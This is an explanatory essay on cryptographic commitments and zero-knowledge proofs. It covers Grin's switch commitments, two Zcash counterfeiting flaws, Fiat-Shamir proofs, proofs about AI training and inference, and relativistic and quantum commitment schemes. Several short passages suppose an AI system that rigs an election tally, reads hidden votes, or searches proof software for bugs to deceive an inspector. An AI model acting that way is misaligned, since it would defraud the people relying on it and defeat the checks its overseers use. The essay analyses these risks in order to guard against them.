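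Designers chose perfect hiding despite this danger because the ledger is public and permanent. If hiding were only computational, a break would expose every past payment. Grin is a currency that uses Pedersen commitments, and its *Introduction to Switch Commitments* argues that binding has to be unconditional only once someone breaks the assumption.

The argument from time is weaker for private money than for voting. An election produces its result within days, but a coin can sit unspent for twenty years, and an owner who learned to break binding in that time could open it to a larger amount. Some designers therefore make a different choice from Pedersen commitments. Alimi (2021), in *On the Use of Pedersen Commitments for Confidential Payments*, describes Zether, a payment protocol that hides amounts with ElGamal encryption, which is perfectly binding but only computationally hiding.

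### Switch commitments

Ruffing and Malavolta call perfectly or statistically binding commitments the obvious protection against counterfeiting, but the range proofs for them are less efficient. Their alternative lets a currency start with computational binding and strengthen the binding later without replacing the coins already on the ledger.

The idea works because an ElGamal commitment contains a Pedersen commitment. The network can record both numbers of the ElGamal pair and check only the Pedersen part for now. Grin computes the extra number from a third public parameter, j. With j = 2, Marta's commitment to 3 units with the random number 5 becomes the pair (9, 6), where 9 is 2⁵ modulo 23 and 6 is the Pedersen commitment.

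1. At first, the network checks only the 6. It accepts the opening (3, 5), and it would also accept (7, 10) from anyone who had found the logarithm.
2. If discrete logarithms come under suspicion, the users of the currency adopt a stricter rule, under which every spender must also match the extra number.
3. From then on (3, 5) still passes, but (7, 10) fails, because 2¹⁰ leaves 12 and not 9.

Marta's old coin is protected without any action on her part, since the number that fixes its amount was there from the start.

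Recording the extra number openly would sacrifice perfect hiding, so an early version of Grin stored only its hash, which took 32 bytes per coin. The hash still reveals the amount to someone who can compute logarithms, because they can work out which extra number each possible amount would require, hash it, and see which one matches.

Before launch, Grin moved to a method that Ruffing described and Wuille had suggested. It needs no extra space:

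1. The wallet picks a random number r′ and forms the ElGamal pair (jʳ′, gᵐ · hʳ′).
2. It hashes the pair and adds the result to r′, which gives r.
3. It publishes only the Pedersen commitment gᵐ · hʳ.

After the switch, a spender has to reveal the pair. Everyone hashes the pair, multiplies its second number by h raised to that hash, and checks that the result equals the published commitment. Each pair fits only one amount. Even someone who could compute any logarithm would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to prepare a commitment with two acceptable pairs, so binding now depends on the hash function.

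Grin states that the privacy of its commitments will never be at risk without action by users. Strictly, hiding in this construction also depends on the hash. For each possible amount, an unbounded reader could search for an r′ that leads to the published commitment, and could rule out about 37% of the wrong amounts because no such r′ exists. The search takes about 2²⁵⁶ steps, which is out of reach for any chip that erases bits.

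After the switch, anyone who spends a coin reveals its ElGamal pair, so the coin's amount is only computationally hidden. Users who can't risk this can keep their privacy by abandoning their coins. Grin leaves the decision to them, because a privacy leak may threaten someone's life while the coins may be worth little.

A more serious limitation is that the switch may come too late. If someone found the logarithm a year earlier and used it secretly, the counterfeit money would by then be in new coins containing valid pairs, and the stricter rule would accept them. Ruffing and Malavolta's protection also requires range proofs that even an unbounded prover cannot fake.

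### Two flaws in Zcash

Zcash, a currency launched in 2016, illustrates how counterfeiting could go undetected in practice. Its private payments hide the sender, recipient and amount, and each includes a zero-knowledge proof that the payment creates no money. Private coins are held in pools, each with its own rules.

In February 2019 the company behind Zcash disclosed that its cryptographer Ariel Gabizon had found a flaw eleven months earlier. The proof system's public parameters included extra elements that no honest user needed, and a cheater could use them to turn a valid proof into a proof of a false statement. The developers kept the flaw secret, and an upgrade in October 2018 replaced the proof system. They found no sign of counterfeiting, but the affected coins had been private for two years, which could have hidden it.

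In April 2026 Shielded Labs, a Zcash development group, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to examine the protocol. In May, with AI help, he found a flaw in Orchard, then the newest pool. The group's *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* reports that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit money inside the pool, and that because of Orchard's privacy there is no cryptographic way to prove whether anyone did. The group thought it unlikely that anyone had, but advised users not to rely on its assessment or anyone else's.

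Both faults were in the proof systems, not the commitments. Nobody had computed a logarithm or opened a commitment to two values. But a binding failure would also cause the ledger to accept a false amount that nobody can see.

The remedy is a turnstile, which counts the coins as they enter and leave a pool, when the amounts are public. If 100 coins entered and a forger made 30 more inside, the network lets out the first 100 and refuses the rest. The total supply stays correct, but the last owners to withdraw bear the loss. The turnstile cannot identify the false coins, so if the owners of five real coins have lost their keys, five false coins can leave in their place. According to Blockworks' *Zcash Token Transparency Filing*, an upgrade on 28 July 2026 retired Orchard in favor of a new pool, Ironwood, whose design the developers have formally verified. Any computer on the network can check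 Ironwood's supply through a turnstile.

### Responses to the December advisory

Zcash's developers began preparing a week before the NSA's advisory on post-quantum schemes. The Block reports that on 26 November 2026 Zakura, which writes software for the network, urged users to leave Sapling, an older pool that still held about 400,000 coins. Sapling's proofs depend on pairings, the elliptic-curve operation that also solves the DDH problem in some groups. Zakura called a practical attack highly speculative, but a successful one would let an attacker forge proofs. The keys and coin records don't depend on pairings, so developers could replace the proof system and keep the records if the network froze the pool before anyone exploited it.

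CryptoPotato's *Zcash Jumps 13% as Bitcoin Sinks to Two-Year Low* reports that after the advisory, another development group, Project Tachyon, wrote that Zcash "cannot accept new shielded pools that are not plausibly post-quantum sound". Soundness prevents counterfeiting, so the group's first demand concerned the money supply rather than privacy.

On 3 December Zakura presented Bonsai, a hash-based signature scheme for Zcash's public payments, and said it hoped to deploy it within weeks. The code repository lists no security proof for the chosen parameters and no outside review. Shielded Labs is working more slowly on a post-quantum private pool called Epoch. iProUP's *Zcash se blinda contra la computación cuántica* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for a production-ready version, and UA.News' *Токен Zcash зріс на 13% за добу на тлі квантовостійкого оновлення* reports that the first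 technical update appeared in November.

Privacy also has an unsolved problem, because the payer sends the recipient the new coin's contents in an encrypted message on the ledger. The Paypers' *Zcash targets quantum-resistant signatures* reports a warning by the designers of Zcash's quantum recovery plan that someone who has a recipient's address could store these messages and decrypt them after a breakthrough. Perfectly hiding commitments don't protect these messages, or the message that a voter sends to the talliers.

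### Which reasons carry over to an agreement with an AI

In 2013, Cuvelier and colleagues were considering a powerful future attacker. In an agreement with an AI system, the other party may already be that powerful. In that case, their argument from timing still supports unconditional hiding for a person's own commitments, but it is not a reason to accept a Pedersen commitment from the system.

Elections have an extra difficulty because Marta commits to her vote but the talliers open the total. By the rule from the van sale, her vote should be unconditionally hidden from the talliers and their total should be unconditionally binding, but the same public commitments cannot provide both. If the talliers use an AI system that can compute discrete logarithms, the system can choose the result with Pedersen ballots or read the votes with ElGamal ballots.

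Anyone who commits to sensitive facts has the same reason as a voter to fear exposure and want unconditional hiding. If Marta had to commit to her medical history before an insurer's AI system quoted a price, and thought the company would be able to read it in ten years, she might leave something out.

The concern about counterfeiting also applies to the AI's side, where it is a reason to choose the opposite guarantee. A currency's users can share the loss from false coins and agree on a stricter rule, but one person with one contract can do neither.

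Switch commitments need an adjustment for the same reason. They depend on someone warning that logarithms can now be computed, and a company whose AI system has just learned to compute them has little incentive to do so. The receiver should therefore demand the ElGamal pair at every opening from the first day. With Grin's method, this doesn't lengthen the public commitment, which is still a single number. This would suit the company that commits in 2026 to the price it will pay for Marta's land in 2056. Whether the company could change the price or a rival could read it would then depend on the hash function instead of logarithms, so the hash function would have to stay secure for the thirty years.

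## Do proofs built on commitments inherit the choice?

Hidden ballots and hidden coins come with zero-knowledge proofs that the committed numbers are allowed. Marta may want a similar proof. On Monday the buyer's system committed to price number 4, which is 9,000 euros, with the ElGamal pair (18, 2). Before she pays a mechanic to examine the van, she would like to know that the price is at least 7,000 euros. The system will prove this without revealing anything else about the price.

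The system is then the prover and Marta is the verifier. She needs soundness, meaning that a prover cannot convince her of a false claim. The system needs zero knowledge, meaning that she learns nothing except that the claim is true. *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP from Any One-Way Function* (Nguyen, Ong and Vadhan, 2006) explains that each guarantee can be statistical or only computational. Cryptographers call a protocol with unconditional soundness a proof and one with only computational soundness an argument.

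### The three-coloring protocol

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave the classic general protocol in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. It uses a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of dots, some joined by lines called edges. A valid three-coloring gives each dot one of three colors so that no edge joins two dots of the same color.

The puzzle can stand in for almost any claim because it is NP-complete. If someone who holds the right secret can show quickly that a claim is true, a computer can translate the claim into a graph that has a valid coloring exactly when the claim is true. Anyone who knows the secret can then work out the coloring. Here the secret is the system's price and random number. One round goes like this:

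1. The prover shuffles the names of the three colors at random and commits to the color of each dot separately.
2. The verifier picks an edge at random.
3. The prover opens the commitments for the two dots at its ends.
4. The verifier checks that the openings are valid and the colors differ.

Marta sees two different random colors in each round. Without the shuffle, she could ask for a new edge every time and reconstruct the whole coloring.

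If the claim is false, every coloring has at least one bad edge. Suppose there are four dots, all joined to one another, which makes six edges. With three colors, at least two dots must match, so Marta catches a cheat with probability at least 1/6 per round. After 36 rounds, a cheat goes undetected with probability at most (5/6)³⁶, or about 0.14%.

With m edges and k rounds, the error is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. For 1,000 edges and an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, k must be at least

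40 × ln 2 / −ln(0.999) ≈ 27.726 / 0.0010005

which is about 27,700 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues use m² rounds, a million here, which pushes the error down to around 10⁻⁴³⁴. If the graph has 500 dots, even 27,700 rounds need 13.9 million commitments, or nearly 900 megabytes at 64 bytes each. The graph for a claim about a real ElGamal commitment would also be much larger than this one. Newer protocols are far more compact, but they raise the same question about commitments.

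### What a strong prover or verifier could do

With perfectly binding commitments, the bad edges are fixed before Marta picks an edge to check, so a prover with unlimited computing power gets caught as often as any other. Goldreich and colleagues rely on this when they note that each encrypted color has a unique decryption. But an unbounded verifier could read all the colors in the first round, so the secrecy is only computational.

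Suppose the prover uses Pedersen commitments instead, with g = 4 and h = 9 as before, and numbers the colors 1, 2 and 3. A prover that knows that 9 is 4⁸ doesn't need a coloring. It can send 6 for some dot and later open it as color 1 with the random number 8, as color 2 with 1, or as color 3 with 5. It sends arbitrary members of the group for all the dots, waits for Marta's edge, and opens the two ends to different colors, so it passes all 27,700 rounds. But an unbounded verifier learns nothing, because every commitment fits all three colors. This version is an argument, the kind of protocol that Brassard and colleagues introduced.

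Hiding gives zero knowledge because someone who has no coloring can fake a record of a round. She guesses an edge, commits to two different random colors at its ends and to 0 everywhere else, and runs the verifier's program to see which edge it picks. If it picks another edge, she discards the attempt and starts again. With 1,000 edges, she needs about 1,000 attempts per round. Her record differs from a real one only inside the unopened commitments, so with Pedersen commitments, fake and real records have exactly the same distribution. Marta therefore gets nothing from the conversation that she could not have made herself.

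The rule from the van sale also applies to proofs. When the system is the prover, Marta should ask for perfectly binding commitments. If she has to prove something about her medical history to an insurer's AI system, she should use perfectly hiding ones, and the insurer then relies on her being unable to compute a discrete logarithm.

Marta needs perfect binding in the original commitment as well as in the protocol, because the claim being proved is about that commitment. Only one price fits the pair (18, 2), so "the price is at least 7,000" is either true or false. If the system had sent only the 2, which is a Pedersen commitment, all eleven prices would fit, and some opening of 7,000 or more would exist whatever the system had chosen. Protocols for such commitments therefore show that the prover *knows* a suitable opening. *ZKBoost* (2026), a method for proving that a prediction model came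 from a committed dataset, defines soundness this way, requiring that a prover with a valid proof "know" such a dataset and model. But a prover who can compute discrete logarithms knows an opening for every price, so Marta would learn nothing even from a protocol that no prover can cheat.

### Can a proof have both guarantees?

Proofs of some claims do inherit the choice. Soundness matters only when the claim is false and zero knowledge only when it is true, so the commitments inside a protocol never have to bind and hide at the same time.

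Ong (2007), in *Unconditional Relationships within Zero Knowledge*, gives an example where the claim to be proved is that two graphs are the same apart from the labels on their vertices. To commit to 0 or 1, the prover randomly shuffles the labels of graph 0 or graph 1 and sends the result.

Suppose the claim is that two graphs are the same up to relabeling, and the commitment to a bit is a randomly shuffled copy of the graph with that number. Each graph has three dots. Graph 0 has one edge, between dots 1 and 2, and graph 1 has one edge, between dots 2 and 3, so the claim is true. A shuffled copy of either graph is equally likely to be any of the three possible graphs with a single edge, so the commitment hides the bit perfectly. If graph 1 has a second edge, the claim is false. A shuffled copy then has one edge or two, depending on the bit, so nobody can open it to the other bit and the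 commitment is perfectly binding. Neither guarantee depends on a hard problem.

This doesn't contradict the limit on commitments, because for any one pair of graphs the scheme has at most one of the two guarantees, depending on whether the claim is true. Ong proves more generally that a type of claim that is easy to check with a secret has a statistical zero-knowledge proof if and only if it has a commitment scheme that is statistically hiding when the claim is true and statistically binding when it is false.

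Three-coloring almost certainly has no such scheme, because a scheme of this kind would also make false claims easy to expose. In the graph example, Marta could secretly shuffle one of the two graphs and ask a powerful prover which one she took. The prover can always tell if the graphs differ, but can only guess if they are the same. A few dozen correct answers would convince her that the graphs differ, even though nobody knows a short written proof of this in general.

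Fortnow, in *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge*, extends this to every type of claim with a perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proof. His argument starts from the faked records, which match the real ones when the claim is true. When the claim is false, the faked records either look wrong at once or show a verifier accepting. A real prover can rarely make a verifier accept a false claim, so the faker must be using advance knowledge of the verifier's random choices, which a real prover lacks. That knowledge leaves traces in the record, which a powerful prover can point out in a single exchange of messages.

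If this worked for three-coloring, a powerful prover could convince Marta in one exchange that a graph has *no* valid coloring. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showed that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a series of problem classes, and most researchers believe that each level contains harder problems than the one below. Aiello and Håstad showed in *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Languages Can Be Recognized in Two Rounds* that a prover can also establish the true claims with two messages, however long the original protocol was. So statistical zero-knowledge proofs exist only for claims whose truth and falsity both have short interactive proofs.

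The limit on commitments is an unconditional theorem, but the limit on proofs depends on the unproven belief that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. Some such assumption is necessary, because if P equaled NP, Marta could find the coloring on her own computer and the prover would not need to send anything. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis claimed in October 2026 would not by itself collapse the hierarchy.

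The limit does not apply to arguments, because Fortnow's proof needs a prover with unlimited power. Nguyen and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, every claim of this kind has a statistically zero-knowledge argument. They also think arguments are often the better choice because, as Brassard and colleagues point out, any cheating by the prover has to happen during the conversation.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash

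That reasoning assumes a conversation, but a company that wants to convince an inspector, a court and a million customers would rather publish one message. A record of its conversation with Marta wouldn't convince them, because anyone can fake one.

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed taking the verifier's random choices from a hash function. The prover makes the commitments for all 27,700 rounds at once, hashes them together with the claim, and uses the output to select the edges. Readers can repeat the calculation, so they don't need to interact with the prover.

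If the hash selects a bad edge, a cheating prover can now change one random number in one commitment and hash again to get a fresh set of edges. Each try succeeds with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, so about 2⁴⁰ tries are enough, which take 18 minutes on a computer that makes a billion tries a second. In a live conversation, the first failure would have exposed the cheat, but here the failed tries never leave the prover's machine.

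Designers respond by adding rounds to shrink the error. An error of 2⁻¹²⁸ takes about 88,700 rounds and forces a cheat to make about 2¹²⁸ tries, far more than any existing computer could. But more rounds alone cannot stop an unbounded prover. It can choose the edges first, color the dots in each round to suit that round's edge, and then vary the random numbers until the hash selects those edges. With a 256-bit hash, this takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries, however many rounds there are.

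A protocol with hash-derived choices is an argument even if every commitment in it is perfectly binding. Deriving the choices from a hash also weakens the case for arguments based on timing, because the prover can make retries in advance. A company that expects an inspection in June can start working on a forged proof in January. The inspector can shorten that time by sending a fresh random string that the prover must include in the hash, or prevent retries by choosing the edges in person.

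### Why very short proofs are arguments

The prover can also shrink the 900 megabytes of commitments. It hashes the commitments in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on for 24 levels until one 32-byte hash remains. It sends only that hash. When the verifier picks an edge, the prover sends the two commitments with their openings and, for each, the 24 neighboring hashes needed to recompute the top one. All 27,700 rounds then take about 48 megabytes. Practical systems also encode the computation so that errors spread widely, so a few dozen or a few hundred checks are enough.

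The 32-byte hash is a commitment to 900 megabytes of data, so it is too short to be perfectly binding. An unbounded prover could wait until it sees the chosen edge, then find other commitments that produce the same hash. This works even if each small commitment is perfectly binding and the verifier chooses every edge live.

### Proofs about AI training and inference

The developer who published a 32-byte hash of its model's weights might use such a protocol to show an inspector how it trained the model, or show a customer that this model produced a given answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a design called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to the training data and weights and proves that the training produced them. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed data, with a proof that the developer did it correctly. According to the survey, training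 is much harder to prove than inference (running the finished model) because it takes longer, involves randomness and requires far more computation.

The recent proposals prove different things, but where their guarantees are clear, soundness is computational. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about the training of language models, promises soundness against every "efficient" malicious prover. Such a prover cannot swap in other weights, change the declared architecture or claim a training score that the committed weights don't reach. The promise doesn't cover a prover that can break the underlying assumptions.

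*Certified but Private* (2026) covers claims such as that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. It defines a commitment as binding if the prover cannot find a second set of weights that fits, even if one exists.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is designed to expose a developer who uses a forbidden training example, skips an update or alters the training settings, provided that its commitments are binding and its proof system is sound. The public sees only short digests, some budgets and whether the run met the policy, so the length limit rules out perfect binding here too.

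*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves a language model's inference layer by layer, using two proofs of about 3.5 kilobytes each per layer, and links the layers with a chain of SHA-256 hashes. A prover who could find a second list of intermediate numbers with the same hash as the true list could finish layer 5 with the true list and start layer 6 from the other one. Every proof would pass, but the final answer would be wrong.

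*FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports a 1.374-megabyte proof for committing to 134.2 million table entries and opening the commitment where needed. That is about one bit for every twelve entries. Even if each entry were a single 0 or 1, a perfectly binding commitment would need at least 16.8 megabytes.

A proof built on a perfectly hiding commitment may still lack unconditional secrecy. *ZKPROV* (2025), which proves that a language model's developer used an approved dataset, relies on a commitment that is perfectly hiding and computationally binding. The commitment's public parameters contain a trapdoor, which a prover could recover by computing one discrete logarithm. The proof system around the commitment has only computational zero knowledge, so a verifier with enough computing power might learn something from the rest of the message. The design therefore has no unconditional guarantee against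 either the prover or the verifier.

Soundness for inference can be unconditional if the verifier may see the model. GKR protocols, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced in 2008, let the verifier check a long computation layer by layer with random questions, and even unlimited computing power does not help the prover cheat. The verifier must know the inputs and weights and choose the questions herself. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) applies GKR protocols to language models. Soundness becomes computational if the developer uses a short commitment to keep the weights secret or derives the questions from a hash.

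Small claims are easier to prove. The system's price fits in a short, perfectly binding commitment, and Marta's phone can choose which edges to check, so an unconditional proof that the price is at least 7,000 euros is feasible with a more compact protocol. A perfectly binding commitment to a large model amounts to an encrypted copy of it. Few developers would hand that over, so the inspector has to trust the proof's computational assumptions.

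She also has to trust the software, which has so far failed sooner than the assumptions, as the two Zcash flaws showed. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a similar case in OpenVM, software for proving that a program ran correctly. Their firm's AI auditor found that one library accepted a number from the prover without checking that it was of the right kind. A cheating prover could use this to make any false pairing equation pass, and programs use such equations to check short proofs, commitment openings and signatures.

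This is the firm's own account of its product, but OpenVM's developers also rated the flaw critical and fixed it in version 1.6.0. The flaw was in the library, not the proof system, so it affected only programs that used the library. An AI system trying to cheat an inspector could search for mistakes like this one with far less effort than it would need to search for a SHA-256 collision.

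## Can help from outside the two parties give both properties?

Yes, both guarantees can hold against unlimited computing power if the parties have an honest third person, a second committer or a suitable physical device, none of which the impossibility proof covers. The parties then have to trust people, places or hardware instead of relying on a computational problem being hard.

### A third party who leaves before the deal

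Rivest (1999), in *Unconditionally Secure Commitment and Oblivious Transfer Schemes*, asked what people could use if P turned out to equal NP and every computational guarantee failed. He adds a trusted initializer, an honest person who gives each side some secret numbers and then takes no further part. Suppose a notary does this for Marta and the buyer's system, using remainders after division by 11:

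1. The notary picks a random line, here y = 7x + 5, and gives it to Marta in a sealed envelope.
2. He picks a random point on that line and gives it to the system. Here it is (6, 3), because 7 × 6 + 5 = 47 leaves 3.
3. Marta commits to price number 3 by sending the height of her line there. Since 7 × 3 + 5 = 26, she sends 4.
4. To open, she sends the 3 and the line. The system checks that the line passes through (3, 4) and through its own point.

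To open the commitment to 7 instead, Marta needs a line that passes through both (7, 4) and the system's point, which she doesn't know. Any line other than the true one meets it at most once, so she succeeds with probability at most 1/11. With a 128-bit prime in place of 11, the chance is about 2⁻¹²⁸, however much she computes.

The impossibility proof does not apply here because the notary linked the two sides' secrets. Marta can still find other lines that fit the 4, but the receiver also checks a number that was in none of the messages between them.

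Rivest's scheme hides the price slightly less well than he states. He writes that every value remains equally likely, but the system can rule one out. It holds (6, 3) and received a 4, and a line has only one height at each position, so the price is not number 6. With a large prime, the notary's point almost never falls on one of the eleven prices, so the leak is negligible. Marta can also remove the leak by sending the sum of her price and the slope, 3 + 7 = 10. The system's point fits all eleven slopes equally well, so the 10 reveals nothing about the price. To change her price she would have to change the slope, and the new line would pass through the system's point only if she guessed where that point is.

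If hiding is perfect, any point the system holds must also lie on a line that fits a different price, so Marta can cheat if she guesses the point. Carlo Blundo and colleagues proved in a 2002 paper that no scheme of this type is perfectly binding.

The notary never learns the price and can leave before Marta chooses it, so he has less to reveal than Goethe's lawyer did. He could still betray her by giving the system a copy of her line, or betray the company by showing her its point. The envelopes also have to be delivered by hand, because if he emailed the numbers, their secrecy would depend on encryption, and so again on a computational assumption.

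### Spreading the trust over several people

If Marta and the company cannot agree on one notary, they can use several. Rivest's version with four notaries tolerates one who secretly works for Marta and another who works for the company. Marta picks a random number c and commits to her price plus c with the first notary's numbers, her price plus 2c with the second's, and so on. A notary who helps the company reveals one of these sums, but the company cannot learn the price from it without knowing c. A notary who helps Marta lets her change one sum, but the other three still lie on a line, so the company can detect the change. With up to s notaries working for Marta and t for the company, the method needs 2s + t + 1 notaries in total.

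Marta can also split the price itself among people who keep the pieces until the opening. If her price is 3, she could pick a random curve that starts at 3, such as 3 + x + 5x² modulo 11, and give seven people its values at x = 1 to 7, which are 9, 3, 7, 10, 1, 2 and 2. Any two of them together learn nothing about the price, because for each possible price, exactly one curve of this form fits both that price and their two values.

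At the opening, the company accepts a price if at least five of the seven values lie on one curve. Two different curves of this form agree in at most two places. A false curve can therefore match at most four values, two honest and two altered, so two dishonest holders cannot change the price.

Marta herself could still cheat when she hands out the values. With two accomplices among the seven holders, she could give the five honest holders values such that three lie on one curve and three on another, with one value on both. The accomplices would later supply values that complete whichever curve suits her. The holders prevent this by comparing check values with each other before they accept their shares, which makes the scheme *verifiable* secret sharing.

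Pedersen's method of checking shares relies on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, but other methods need no such assumption. If fewer than a third of the holders are dishonest, both guarantees can be perfect. Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or showed in 1989 that any honest majority is enough if the parties have private channels and a broadcast channel and accept a tiny chance of error. Their method lets a recipient detect an altered share with a check that, as Rivest points out, is much like the notary's line and point.

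### Two committers who cannot talk

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or and three colleagues suggested splitting the committer into two agents who cannot communicate. *Multi-Prover Commitments Against Non-Signaling Attacks* gives a simple scheme of this type. The first agent answers a random question a with x = r + ab, where b is the committed value and r is a random number both agents know.

Suppose the company runs two copies of its system, which have agreed on r = 2 and on price number 4. Marta questions the first copy, and a friend of hers waits with the second:

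1. Marta sends the first copy a random number, a = 7.
2. The copy replies with 2 + 7 × 4 = 30, which is 8 modulo 11.
3. Later, the second copy opens by telling the friend the price number, 4, and r = 2.
4. Marta and her friend compare notes and check that 2 + 7 × 4 gives 8.

The 8 hides the price perfectly, because r is equally likely to be any number. To open to 3 instead, the second copy would have to claim r = 9, since 9 + 7 × 3 is also 8. The two claims for r differ by 7, which is a, so a copy that knew both would also know a. But only the other copy received a, and with 128-bit numbers the second copy's chance of guessing it is 2⁻¹²⁸. A single unbounded committer would find the second opening at once, but here the copy that has to open doesn't have a.

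The two copies may be identical. Fillinger (2019), in *Two-Prover Bit-Commitments*, allows the agents to share any amount of random data and to plan their behavior together in advance. The second copy can work out what the first would reply to every possible question, but not which question Marta drew. Isolation here means only that no information about a reaches the second copy before it opens. If Marta asks her question on Monday and the opening is on Friday, the copies must stay cut off from each other until then, with no network between them, no shared storage and no engineer who visits both.

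### Coordination without communication

Agents who share entangled quantum particles, whose measurement results are linked, can coordinate their answers without communicating. Fillinger reports that the scheme above remains binding against such agents, although with a weaker bound. If the receiver instead accepts openings in which only 85% of the bits match, the scheme is still binding against agents without entanglement, but entangled agents can open to either value because they can match each bit about 85% of the time.

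One can also imagine devices more strongly linked than quantum theory allows. If one device receives a and the other receives b, they output numbers x and r that always satisfy x = r + ab. Each number looks random by itself, so the devices can't carry a message, but they would still let the second agent open to any value.

Fehr and Fillinger prove that such "non-signaling" strategies break every single-round, two-agent scheme that hides almost perfectly. When a simple scheme like this one hides perfectly, the agents can attack it by copying honest behavior, except that the second agent chooses b at the end. The first agent's reply does not depend on b, because the scheme is hiding. The second agent's opening does not depend on a, because honest agents cannot communicate. The attack is therefore non-signaling.

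Nobody has found such devices in nature, so this objection is mainly theoretical. Adding a third agent resolves it, if the receiver requires that agent to give the same r as the second. If the agents could usually open to either 0 or 1, the receiver could ask the second agent to open to 0 and the third to open to 1, and the difference between their answers would be a, the first agent's question. Those two agents can't learn that question without communication.

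In *Jamming Extensions of Quantum Correlations Lead to Hidden Superluminal Signaling*, Ramanathan, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a gap in this defense. In some arrangements of the three agents in space and time, relativity alone would not forbid one of them from changing the correlation between the other two's answers. The same paper proves that adding this effect to quantum theory would also allow faster-than-light messages, so the attack works only if quantum theory is wrong.

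### Enforcing the isolation with the speed of light

Marta cannot verify that the company has cut the connection between its two copies. Adrian Kent's *Unconditionally Secure Bit Commitment* (1999) proposes a scheme in which she doesn't need to. The receiver's two agents stand far apart and demand answers before light could carry a question from one agent to the other.

A single exchange of this kind protects a commitment only briefly. *Experimental bit commitment based on quantum communication and special relativity* (2013) describes an experiment between Geneva and Singapore, 9,354 km apart through the Earth, in which the commitment lasted 15.6 milliseconds. The maximum for any two places on Earth is about 21 milliseconds.

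The committer's agents make the commitment last longer by repeatedly renewing it. The first agent commits to the value using a secret number r₁. The second agent has to fix r₁ before a light signal carrying the first question could arrive. Instead of revealing r₁, the second agent commits to it under a fresh question, using another secret r₂. The first agent then commits to r₂, and so on. At the end, an agent reveals the last secret, and the receiver works backward to the value.

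*Practical relativistic bit commitment* (Lunghi and Kaniewski, 2014) revisited the classical two-agent scheme on which this method builds. The multi-round version first ran for two milliseconds, with six rounds between Geneva and Bern. The best security proof then required messages to double in length with every round, which ruled out long commitments. Two later, independent proofs showed that the error grows only in proportion to the number of rounds.

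Verbanis, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment*, used this result to sustain a commitment for 24 hours between two sites in Geneva. The sites were 7.0 km apart, a distance light crosses in 23.3 microseconds. The committer's agents had to answer within 3 microseconds, and the experimenters added a safety margin of 3.3 microseconds, so a new round could start every 17 microseconds. The full run took about five billion rounds, each with a 16-byte question and a 16-byte answer, for a total of 162 gigabytes. The committer's chance of cheating successfully was at most 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Checking the opening took 72 hours on an ordinary computer, but Verbanis and colleagues estimate that a dedicated chip would need about 90 minutes.

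The method needs less data when the receiver's agents are farther apart. If they were 10,000 km apart, the committer's agents would have 20 milliseconds to answer, and a year would use 81 gigabytes. Keeping the company's price for Marta's land secret and fixed until 2056 would take about 2.4 terabytes. But the committer's agents would have to keep answering throughout those thirty years, and the commitment would lapse if one answer arrived late.

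The proofs for these long commitments cover only agents that share ordinary data, not entangled particles. The survey *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) still gives 24 hours as the longest demonstration and claims security only against classical attacks for the multi-round method. It also warns that building such a commitment into a larger protocol requires care.

A more recent experiment does cover entangled agents, but for a much shorter task. *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports running the three-coloring protocol with two provers 300 meters apart. One prover commits to the colors of all the dots, and the other opens the two ends of a randomly chosen edge. Both must answer within a microsecond, the time light takes to travel between them.

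Entanglement complicates the proof. A relativistic commitment guarantees only that the chances of opening to each color add up to at most slightly more than 1, and a one-third chance for each color would satisfy that. Weng and colleagues therefore analyze the exchange as a game played by two separated players, and show that cheaters who face a bad edge pass with probability barely more than 1/2. This doubles the number of rounds needed compared with a perfectly binding commitment.

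For a graph with 588 vertices and 1,097 edges, reducing the error to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ takes about 219,000 rounds, which the equipment completed in 0.22 seconds. An earlier design with the same kind of guarantee would have needed about 10,000 years. Two separated provers can thus give a proof of three-colorability that is unconditionally sound and unconditionally zero-knowledge, which a single prover almost certainly cannot do.

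### Why quantum messages alone do not help

Quantum messages might seem to be another way to get both properties, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. A photon can carry a bit in one of two ways, upright or diagonal. Measuring it the same way gives the bit, while measuring it the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit.

Suppose Marta encodes a random bit in a photon, using the upright basis to commit to 0 and the diagonal basis to commit to 1, and sends it to the receiver, who stores it. To open the commitment, she names the basis and the bit, and the receiver measures the photon to check. Hiding is perfect because, when the bit is random, every measurement has the same outcome probabilities for both bases.

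Marta can cheat by preparing an entangled pair, sending one photon and keeping the other. If she measures hers upright, she learns what the receiver will find by measuring upright, and the same is true for diagonal, so she can wait until Friday to choose the direction. Sending a hundred photons does not help, because she can do the same with each of them.

Dominic Mayers, and separately Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau, proved in 1997 that this attack works in general. In any quantum protocol, the committer can replace every random choice and measurement with entangled particles that she keeps. If the receiver's part looks the same for 0 and for 1, she can turn one commitment into the other by an operation on her own part. This operation corresponds to the second opening in the ordinary proof. If hiding is only nearly perfect, the attack still almost always succeeds.

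Quantum protocols can achieve both properties with an added physical assumption, for example that nobody can store many photons without errors. In *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions*, Dunnill and Doosti (2026) instead use a chip whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can copy.

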